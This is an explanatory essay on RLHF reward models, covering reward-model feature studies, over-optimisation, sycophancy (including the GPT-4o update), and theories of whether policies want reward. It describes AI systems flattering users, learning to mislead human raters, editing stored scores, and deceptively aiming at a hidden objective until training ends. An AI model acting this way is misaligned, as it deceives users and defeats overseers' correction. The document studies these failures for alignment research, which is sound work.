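A readout w points at a concept such as honesty in a narrow sense if w·v is positive for the honesty direction v, since moving the final hidden state along v then raises the score. Developers usually want to know whether a more honest response will score higher. That depends on how the backbone turns text into a hidden state, which w contains no information about. If the backbone moves the state along v whenever a response sounds careful, a readout with a large w·v rewards careful-sounding responses, including false ones. Testing whether more honest responses score higher requires changing the text and measuring the score.

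### Features inside reward models

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) was an early attempt to identify what a reward model responds to. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Riggs used sparse autoencoders with 32,000 features at each of six layers. From the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps, he shortlisted about 300 features with a fast approximation, then removed each one and recorded how the score changed. He also wrote new responses to check his interpretation of the features.

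Many of the influential features were superficial. Web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know" all lowered the score. Web addresses did so even when the alternative was an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding a thank-you and a "No problem!" to a correct answer raised the score, as did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. Removing the relevant features reduced these effects but usually did not eliminate them. Riggs also saw features for staying on topic and for correct grammar, which he thought were consistent with helpfulness.

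Riggs suggested that a reward model mostly reuses concepts from pretraining and learns few new ones, but he called this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. His experiments do not settle it, because he examined only the finished reward model.

The labels can explain at least some of the superficial features. A commenter searched the training comparisons and found 940 pairs where only the rejected response contained a web address and 199 where only the chosen one did. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that used only this cue would score the response with the link lower by ln(940 / 199), or about 1.55 points. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, a gap of 0.33. The direction of both cues matches the labels, but a fixed penalty on links counts against the preferred response in the 199 pairs where only that response had one.

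Riggs thought a reward model built on a stronger language model would have fewer silly features. He also noted that his hand-written tests were unlike real assistant responses, so the reward model might score ordinary text more sensibly.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model. They trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama model processing general web text, then froze its encoder, the part that turns a hidden state into feature strengths. They replaced the model's later layers with this encoder and one weight per feature, so the score is the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. Then they trained the weights and the remaining Llama layers on 80,000 preference pairs.

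The version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a public test set, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Reward. When the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. This gives some support to Riggs's hypothesis, since features learned from ordinary text, before the model saw any preference labels, improved the reward model. However, the reward model scored only 68.5 on factuality, compared with 82.9 for GPT-4.1 acting as a judge.

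Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features from the texts that activated them. In the examples they print, the weights have sensible signs, negative for harmful advice and offensive language and positive for ethical considerations and "calculations and programming." When they multiplied the weight on a safety feature, scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere.

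The feature names are less precise than they look. One of the three sample texts for the ethics feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Two of the three for the calculation feature are final answers in a box, the usual format for a finished maths solution. A feature that mostly detects the box would also reward wrong answers in that format.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, ran into this problem in a related setting. They trained an autoencoder on a model's hidden states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. After they selected the features that best distinguished the two groups, the groups separated cleanly. But 99 percent of the high-reward answers contained a boxed result, compared with 69 percent of the others, and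 a simple classifier that used only word counts ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one about 83 percent of the time in cross-validation. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. The researchers concluded that their features mostly tracked whether an answer was complete and well formed. Their rewards did not come from an RLHF readout, but it would be useful to check whether word counts or formatting explain any feature that someone names from a handful of texts.

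Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters that they had trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They ranked 16,384 features by how much each one's activity differed, in either direction, between chosen and rejected responses. They then asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the top features were to safety and kept the 32 rated highest. This filter deliberately discards features that separate chosen from rejected responses for reasons unrelated to safety, so the result does not show how much of the score depends on surface cues. The ranking also does not use w.

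According to GPT-4o, the top feature captures content that engages in or promotes harm and discrimination. Yet by the researchers' formula, the feature is more active in chosen responses. Presumably it responds to the topic, which a refusal also has to mention.

Their label experiments are more informative. They used the 32 features to find the pairs that taught safety most strongly, flipped the labels on 5 percent of the data, and retrained the reward model. The table shows RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model.

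| How the researchers chose the flipped 5% | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the size of the score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping 0.5 percent of the labels, or about 500 pairs, cut the safety score to 83.1 when the pairs were selected using the features. Random flips did not cause a similar drop. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic on systematic rater errors. It also shows that the reward model's judgement on safety came largely from its labels, since flipping a small share of them lowered the safety score while general chat scores held steady.

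### What one preference dataset teaches

If the labels matter this much, developers can look for unwanted lessons in them before any training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this with Dolci, an open preference dataset, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained policies with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate readout but still takes its learning signal from which response the labels prefer.

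The method starts with an autoencoder at layer 24 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It groups features that tend to be active together into concepts, and groups the preference pairs by which concepts appear in either response. Within each group of pairs, it measures how much more often a concept appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one, and subtracts the same figure for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features of all kinds. A second version groups pairs by the kind of prompt, which helps find lessons that apply only in narrow situations.

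The researchers then trained the model and compared its responses before and after training. The dataset-wide method predicted the changes in concepts with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The prompt-based method reached only 0.58, partly because many of the groups it finds make up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

Dolci contains many examples that reward complying with unsafe requests. After training, the model refused fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, so it seems to have learned to comply in general. The prompt-based method found narrower patterns. The labels favoured writing fan fiction on questionable themes, recognising which public benchmark a question came from, agreeing with users who proposed speculative physics, and adding links to answers on sensitive subjects. The trained model's links were almost always made up.

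Links lowered the score in Riggs's reward model, but here a model learned from the labels to add them. Whether links raise or lower the score depends on which dataset the developers happened to use, and has little to do with whether the links are useful.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to remove single concepts from the learning signal. Their reasoning uses a standard result about training a policy on a score r with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀. The best policy is

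π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If r is a sum of concept scores, each concept multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor. Suppose β is 1 and flattery adds 0.41 to the score. Relative to an otherwise equal honest response, a flattering one becomes e^0.41, or about 1.5 times, as likely as it was at the start. To cancel this, developers can train on

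r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept and λ sets how much to subtract. With s = 0.41 and λ = 1, the factor returns to 1.

The method worked well on formatting. Training on Dolci increased the use of bold text, tables, emoji and similar decoration, and subtracting a formatting score brought their use back towards earlier rates with little loss of general ability. But subtracting a score for one kind of decoration usually reduced the others too. Scores based on autoencoder features were more selective than most, though they removed less decoration overall.

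The researchers could strengthen a concept by reversing the sign. Adding weight to refusals made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refuse harmful requests more often while keeping much of the accuracy they had gained from training.

The four narrow behaviours were harder to remove. For each one, the researchers report the best of several methods, including subtraction and filtering out training examples. Even the best method only partly undid the effect of training, and the reduction was statistically reliable only for the made-up links. On general tests of sycophancy, the model already scored high before preference training, and the training changed this only slightly. Subtracting a sycophancy score brought sycophancy back to roughly its starting level but no lower, because most of it was already in the policy before preference training. Very strong subtraction damaged general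 ability.

### Approval, and cues that go beyond it

The readouts of existing reward models seem mostly to reflect the choices in their training data, along with surface cues, which they sometimes weight more heavily than people did. Concepts close to the intended one also affect the score. For example, harmful advice lowers it and staying on topic raises it. The best reward models rank most test pairs correctly. But no study here finds a readout that measures correctness or honesty separately from whatever accompanied them in the labels, and some of the remaining weight comes from the base model's leanings.

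Sycophancy is the best-known example. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Newer reward models vary in how much they favour sycophancy. Both models that Nadaf tested scored flattery well below honest correction, although he used only two pairs of answers. On many prompts, the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured answers that agreed with the user's mistake.

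*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that reward models favor surface cues more than people do. It compares responses with versions that exaggerate one of five qualities: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. Reward models preferred the exaggerated version more than 60 percent of the time. Across the five qualities, the average correlation with human preference labels was −0.12, so people if anything slightly disliked them, while the average correlation with a strong reward model's choices was +0.36.

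The two figures would be close if the readout measured only what those people approved of. The raters who labeled that reward model's training data may have had different tastes, which would explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that length and structure accompany good answers in much of the training data, just as correctness and welcome went together in the type A pairs, so a reward model can put weight on length and structure and lose little accuracy.

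A reward model can also depart from its labels in a useful direction. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined open reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Where language models labelling the same pairs disagreed with the human choice, the reward models also disagreed with it 26 percent of the time. Some of these cases may be the outcome Wentworth hoped for, in which a pretrained concept outweighs a careless label. But the researchers found that many came from ambiguous pairs, where it is unclear who was right, so the 26 percent can't be counted as success or failure without separately checking the answers.

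To reduce the preference for exaggerated responses, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on artificial pairs in which the exaggerated response was the rejected one. This weakened the preference but did not eliminate it, and it did not lower overall benchmark accuracy.

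## What happens when a policy is optimised against the readout

The best public reward models rank most test pairs as people do, but those pairs consist of ordinary responses. Training a policy on the score makes high-scoring responses more common, including kinds that were rare when raters supplied the labels. Training especially favours responses whose scores are too high.

Suppose the starting policy corrects the user who is sure that 18 − 12 = 5 in 99 percent of its responses and agrees in 1 percent, and the readout mistakenly scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If two responses are sampled from this policy, one will correct the user and the other agree only about 2 percent of the time, so a test on sampled pairs would rarely expose the mistake. How much the mistake affects the trained policy depends on how hard developers optimise against the readout.

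### The best policy for a given score

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, developers train the policy to maximise

average of r under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here KL is the average, over the new policy's responses, of ln(π/π₀), and β is again the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability onto some response y. The total changes at the rate

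r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) − β

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, or else moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would raise the total. So ln(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant, which gives the formula that Bhalla and colleagues relied on:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels in the ratio of the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds between them by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. Before training, the odds of the flattering answer are 1 to 99.

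| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the flattering answer | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 97% | 4.3 |

The readout is the same in all three rows. A much milder error can have the same effect if the penalty is weak enough. When 60 percent of raters choose the flattering answer, the best-fitting gap is ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.05, that factor is about 3,300, and the flattering answer again goes from 1 percent to 97 percent of responses.

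Real training only approximates this optimum, because the same weights produce all of a policy's responses and developers stop well before convergence. The formula still shows which way training pushes. Shapira and colleagues used it to prove that the rate of any behaviour changes by the covariance between that behaviour and e^(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z. Under light optimisation, the direction of the change depends only on whether responses with the behaviour score higher on average than responses without it. Under heavy optimisation, a few very high scores can determine the direction.

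For example, suppose half of the starting policy's responses are honest and all score 1. The other half are flattering, and 99 in 100 of those score 0, while one in 100 scores 3. Flattery scores 0.97 points lower on average, so the readout seems sound. Training at β = 1 cuts flattery from 50 to 30 percent of responses, but training at β = 0.25 raises it to 97 percent, and nearly all of those flattering responses are the rare kind that scores 3.

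The same result means a policy that is sure of its facts has some protection. The shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability of flattery, so the shift is small for a policy that almost never flatters.

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction with best-of-N sampling, in which a policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They first sorted prompts by whether a public reward model gave higher average scores to agreeing or to correcting responses, which a different language model had written. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where correction scored higher, which were the majority. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than its counterpart without that training.

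### Measuring over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues made the best-known early measurement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts and varied the strength of the KL penalty. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's liking for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries were full of tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model apparently scored highly.

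People judged the summaries in that experiment, so the fall shows that the reward model's scores diverged from its raters' judgements, but it cannot reveal errors in those judgements.

Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

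best-of-N sampling: R = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − c·ln d)

The constants a and c depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2c and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If a = 1 and c = 0.2, the peak is at a KL of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to the best of 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to the best of 60,000.

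If the score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, quality would not peak and then fall as the score rose. A higher score would always mean higher expected quality, though the gain in quality would be smaller than the gain in score. If the noise had a third of the variance of the quality, for example, each extra point of score would bring three-quarters of a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so either the noise was of another kind or the small models made more systematic errors on the responses that optimisation reached.

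More labels raised the peak and reduced the fall, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise noticeably more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

The pattern does not depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained directly on preference labels, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length did not eliminate overoptimisation.

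The newest measurements relate the safe amount of optimisation to the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This relationship explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results and still held when they added noise to the labels.

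One theory treats a policy as choosing from a large pool of responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. On average, the best of m draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so 100,000 comparisons could support a gain of at most about 4.9σ, and a million about 5.4σ, even if every response suited every prompt. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the KL divergence they can justify by only 2.3 nats. Beyond that limit, the comparisons give no information to guide further optimisation, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the score.

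This is a best case for RLHF, because the gold model that measures quality also produces the labels, so they contain no consistent rater error.

### Approval without correctness

Detecting rater error requires a measure of quality that is more accurate than the raters' judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) got this measure by using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program. For the reading task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each of two reward models, one built on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of such arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot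 study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students were then paid to judge responses from before and after training, without being told which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them, and people became worse at judging which responses were correct.

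| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policy gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the change.

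Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how natural the experiment was. They reran the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage. The trained policy answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time. Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy under the general reward model rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

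*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study. With the truncation restored and the critique's other changes kept, accuracy stayed near chance, although the score no longer rose at accuracy's expense. In this version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long documents.

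The critics seem right that the original result does not show what a carefully built RLHF pipeline does by default. But the same explanation fits both versions. A score computed without the passage can depend only on how the argument reads, so the policy improved that. Once the facts could affect the score, being right was the easier way to raise it. The raters in Lang and colleagues' theory, who see only part of an agent's work, are closer to the first situation. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

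### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest such case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

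A weighted sum of signals can change direction in this way when only the weights change. Suppose the primary signal scores flattery 1 point below honesty and a signal based on user clicks scores it 1.5 points above. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery scores 0.75 points lower overall, and training suppresses it. With equal weights, it scores 0.25 points higher, and training amplifies it. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers are only illustrative.

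OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. The model did well on automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway based on the user results. Those results measured the same approval that the new signal rewarded, so they were unlikely to reveal the fault.

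OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company did not report training a version without the new signal. The account is good evidence that a deployed model drifted towards seeking approval, but weaker evidence about which change caused it. It also gives some support to the more hopeful view, since the earlier mix of signals had apparently kept sycophancy to a tolerable level.

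### Biases that travel with good responses

Training can amplify a bias even if raters don't like it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies policies whose better responses also carry an unwanted feature. The preference data consists of the policy's own responses, and each label records which response raters preferred but not why.

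Researchers deliberately fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it tended to write either a good answer mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41 percent of pairs only the chosen response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. In a survey of human raters, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent. Between responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79 percent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself.

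These labels resemble those for the type A pairs, where every correct answer was also welcome, so the labels could not separate the two features. The reward model that Hahm and colleagues trained on them scored the version with "AI" higher in 77 percent of new pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning against that model raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19 percent to nearly all, as did direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1's quality ratings also rose.

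In a version without the trigger phrase, the policy mentioned "AI" in 45 percent of its responses. Choosing the response that the reward model scored highest raised that share to 65 percent with two responses to choose from, 82 percent with four and 97 percent with sixteen. If the reward model had always ranked a response with "AI" first, the share would have been 70 percent (1 − 0.546²) with two responses and 91 percent with four, so selection came fairly close to the maximum possible.

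Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four strong public reward models, all of which preferred responses without "AI" when content was similar. Selecting the best of several responses still increased the bias, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained the word. When the word was only weakly linked to quality, selecting the best of sixteen responses raised the share of responses containing it from 11 to 33 percent, and when there was no link the share did not rise. The same method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

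They then tested remedies that other researchers had designed against over-optimisation:

- WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, did not slow the bias, which still reached 100 percent of responses.
- InfoRM, which tries to squeeze irrelevant information out of the reward model, held the bias to 59 percent. But the trained policy beat the starting one in only 64 percent of comparisons, against more than 90 percent with WARM.
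- RRM, which trains on altered data to separate relevant from irrelevant features, reached 67 percent bias and a 70 percent win rate.
- Collecting fresh labels from the trained policy and retraining the reward model had little effect for the first three rounds. By the fifth round it suppressed the bias substantially, because almost every response now mentioned "AI" and the word no longer distinguished winners from losers. Quality also improved more slowly.

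Hahm and colleagues suggest detecting the problem by checking whether a policy's responses to the same prompt fall into two clusters with different scores, but their detector raised false alarms 56 percent of the time.

The link between bias and quality in these experiments was artificial and strong, and the researchers say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training. Weaker links certainly exist, as with length and formatting. When the researchers mixed constructed pairs into ordinary ones, 5 percent was enough to produce about as much amplification as the original tampered data.

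### How far restraint helps

Defenders of RLHF can accept all of this and reply that developers limit optimisation. They penalise drift, stop early and collect new labels as the policy changes, which keeps the policy producing responses that the reward model scores accurately.

When the errors originate in the reward model itself, there is decent evidence that optimising against it can improve true quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores rose before they fell, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps the gain. Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the possible damage. If true quality is normally distributed under the starting policy, with standard deviation σ, a policy within a KL divergence of K from it can lose at most σ√(2K) in average quality, which is also the most it can gain. At a KL of 0.08, that is 0.4σ. However, rare and severe failures don't fit a normal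 distribution, so the bound is of little use for them.

Penalising KL had nearly the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner without improving the best score available at any given KL, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Neither method makes the reward model's score more accurate. Both need a stopping point, and the reward model's score keeps rising past it. They could locate the gold score's peak because they had the gold model, whereas a developer has to rely on fresh human judgements or tests with known answers. KL is also an unreliable gauge across methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal even when its KL is small.

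The defence is much weaker where the raters are consistently wrong. If the score favours flattery on average, Shapira and colleagues' result implies that flattery increases from the lightest optimisation onward, so stopping earlier limits the increase but can't produce the decrease developers want. In the worked example, flattery rose from 1 to 97 percent at a KL divergence of 4.3, well below the limit of about 12 that the most generous reading of Aouad and colleagues' theory would allow for 100,000 labels. New labels from the same raters would repeat the mistake.

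Developers could penalise agreement with false claims by subtracting from the score, as Bhalla and colleagues did with single concepts. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops training from increasing flattery, but they have not tested it in training. The penalty requires a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality when the user only implies a belief. Shapira and colleagues expect a policy trained against an imperfect detector to exploit the detector's errors too.

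## Whether the trained policy cares about what the reward model measures

Suppose developers solved every measurement problem, so that the readout put weight only on correctness. The honest answer to 18 − 12 would then outscore the flattering one, whatever the user or the raters hoped to hear. The trained policy still might not care about correctness, because the readout never becomes part of the policy.

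In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the policy samples a response y to a prompt x, and training then changes the policy's weights θ by

Δθ = η (r − r̄) ∇ ln π(y|x)

Here η is the step size, r is the response's score, r̄ is the average score of recent responses, and ∇ ln π(y|x) is the direction of weight change that increases the response's probability fastest. The difference between the score and the average determines how far the weights move, and whether they move towards the response or away from it. The reward model affects the update only through these scores, so two reward models that give the same scores to the sampled responses produce identical updates, whatever each measures.

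A policy choosing between a right and a wrong answer might weigh correctness, with strength u_c, and whether people will approve, with strength u_a. The log-odds of the right answer are then u_c + u_a on ordinary prompts, where people prefer the right answer, and u_c − u_a on awkward prompts, where they prefer the wrong one. If pretraining left u_c at 0 and u_a at 2, the policy would answer correctly 88 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 12 percent on awkward ones.

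Training on ordinary prompts with the perfect readout raises both strengths by the same amount, because both favour the response that scored well. When they reach 1.3 and 3.3, the policy is right 99 percent of the time on ordinary prompts but only 12 percent on awkward ones. If training includes awkward prompts, the perfect readout corrects the policy, but slowly when they are rare. With one awkward prompt in a hundred, the policy needs about 11.5 times as much training to be right half the time on awkward prompts as it needs to reach 99 percent on ordinary ones.

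### Motives that earn the same score

Many different motives would lead a policy to answer 6 in training.

| What the policy's choices aim at | Why it answers 6 in training | Where its behaviour would differ |
|---|---|---|
| The intended concept | 6 is correct | Nowhere that matters to developers |
| Approval | People usually approve of right answers | Someone clearly wants to hear 5 |
| The scoring process | 6 gets a high score | It can raise the score without answering well, for instance by editing the file that stores it |
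| Playing a persona | The character it imitates is honest | A prompt calls up a different character |
| An unrelated goal | A low score would change its weights and get in the way of the goal | It expects no further training |

A persona is a character with consistent traits, which a language model can imitate because its pretraining text is full of such characters.

A perfect readout penalizes an approval-seeking policy whenever someone wants the wrong answer, provided training includes such cases. It never penalizes a policy that aims at the score, because no response can earn more than the highest-scoring one. The same is true of a flawed readout, which is why Wentworth expects training on ratings to aim a system at the rating process. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic deliberately produced something close to this motive by training a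 model to pursue whatever reward models favour. Their result shows that a policy can be trained to do this, but it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Internalised, pointed to, or only modelled

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is an early and detailed account of why a policy's good scores don't establish its motive. It considers trained networks that search for actions serving an objective of their own. Developers choose the training objective, but training selects networks by their outputs, so it doesn't directly select the internal objective.

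In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. Training rewards the agent when the lamp is lit. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp lit behave identically, so training cannot favor one over the other. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but this makes no difference if both agents press the button equally often.

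They also expect networks to learn proxies because proxies take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is much easier. This part of the argument is weaker for a language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about honesty before reinforcement learning begins.

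Suppose training goes on long enough, over varied enough tasks, that the policy does whatever the training objective favours. Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways this could come about. With honesty as the training objective, they look like this:

- **Internalised:** training has built honesty into the policy's own objective.
- **Pointed to:** the policy has a concept of honesty as part of its general knowledge, and its objective refers to that concept. If the concept improves, so does the behaviour.
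- **Deceptive:** the policy has the same concept but uses it only to work out what will score well, while aiming at something else.

The hopeful view of reward models depends mainly on the pointed-to outcome, in which a small change connects an existing concept to the policy's choices. The researchers were doubtful about this outcome. A network needs a model of the training objective before its own objective can refer to that model. They thought a network with such a model would probably become deceptive if its objective extended beyond the next weight update, if it knew that training selects it for something and roughly what, and if it expected the threat of modification to end.

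They illustrate the incentive with a robot whose objective is to reach corner B of a grid while training rewards corner A. The robot makes two runs in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A on both training runs, it can go to B on all three later runs.

Carlsmith's point about concepts that models learn early applies here, because training could attach a policy's choices to its concept of honesty before the policy has a reason to deceive anyone. This is probably the optimists' best argument about motives. Their case is also stronger because a policy scored on single responses has little obvious need for objectives that outlast an update, and Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would encourage such objectives. But the policy also has a concept of what raters reward,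 and its objective could refer to that instead of honesty. Even when a policy's objective points to the training objective, Hubinger and colleagues note, the policy follows the training objective and not necessarily what the programmers intended.

Computation and description length favour different outcomes. An internalised objective saves computation because the policy doesn't have to work out the training objective or look for chances to defect. A policy that points to the objective, or a deceptive one, can have a shorter description because it looks up the objective's details as needed. The researchers call their analysis speculative, and nobody has measured how strongly either consideration affects a language model.

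### Whether training makes a policy want the score

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that we should not expect policies to seek reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A chat policy that was a reward optimiser would prefer a high score for an empty response to a low score for a correct answer.

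In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts away trash. The reward strengthens whatever computations were active at the time, which mostly concern trash. The robot later learns that the button causes the reward, but it has no particular reason to seize the button, because its thoughts about the button have never been rewarded. Turner thinks reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that it is a mistake to treat it as a statement of what the agent should want.

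Training selects agents that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

In the discussion under Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objected that once a policy understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than just trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour score-seeking over time. Another commenter replied that an agent that already wanted the task done might avoid situations where reward and task differ. Christiano thought this could work only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.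 Lukas Finnveden applied the objection to RLHF, arguing that a policy can almost always do slightly better by working out what will get the highest rating from humans.

A perfect readout would meet Christiano's condition during training, so the quality of the readout affects the policy's motives as well as the measurement. Wherever a real readout is flawed, a score-seeking policy scores higher than an honest one, though the advantage may be tiny. With the readout fitted to fallible raters, which had weights of 0.90 on correctness and 1.30 on welcome, an honest policy loses 0.41 points on each awkward prompt. If one prompt in a hundred is awkward, the loss is about 0.004 points per prompt on average.

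Turner limits his claim to a family of methods that includes the ones most often used in RLHF, and he says he had not analysed what happens when the agent starts as a pretrained language model. This is a serious gap, because a language model has read about reward, raters and possibly RLHF itself, while the trash robot has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. His argument that training has no such thoughts to strengthen is therefore weaker for a policy that starts as a language model, though training could equally strengthen that policy's concept of honesty.

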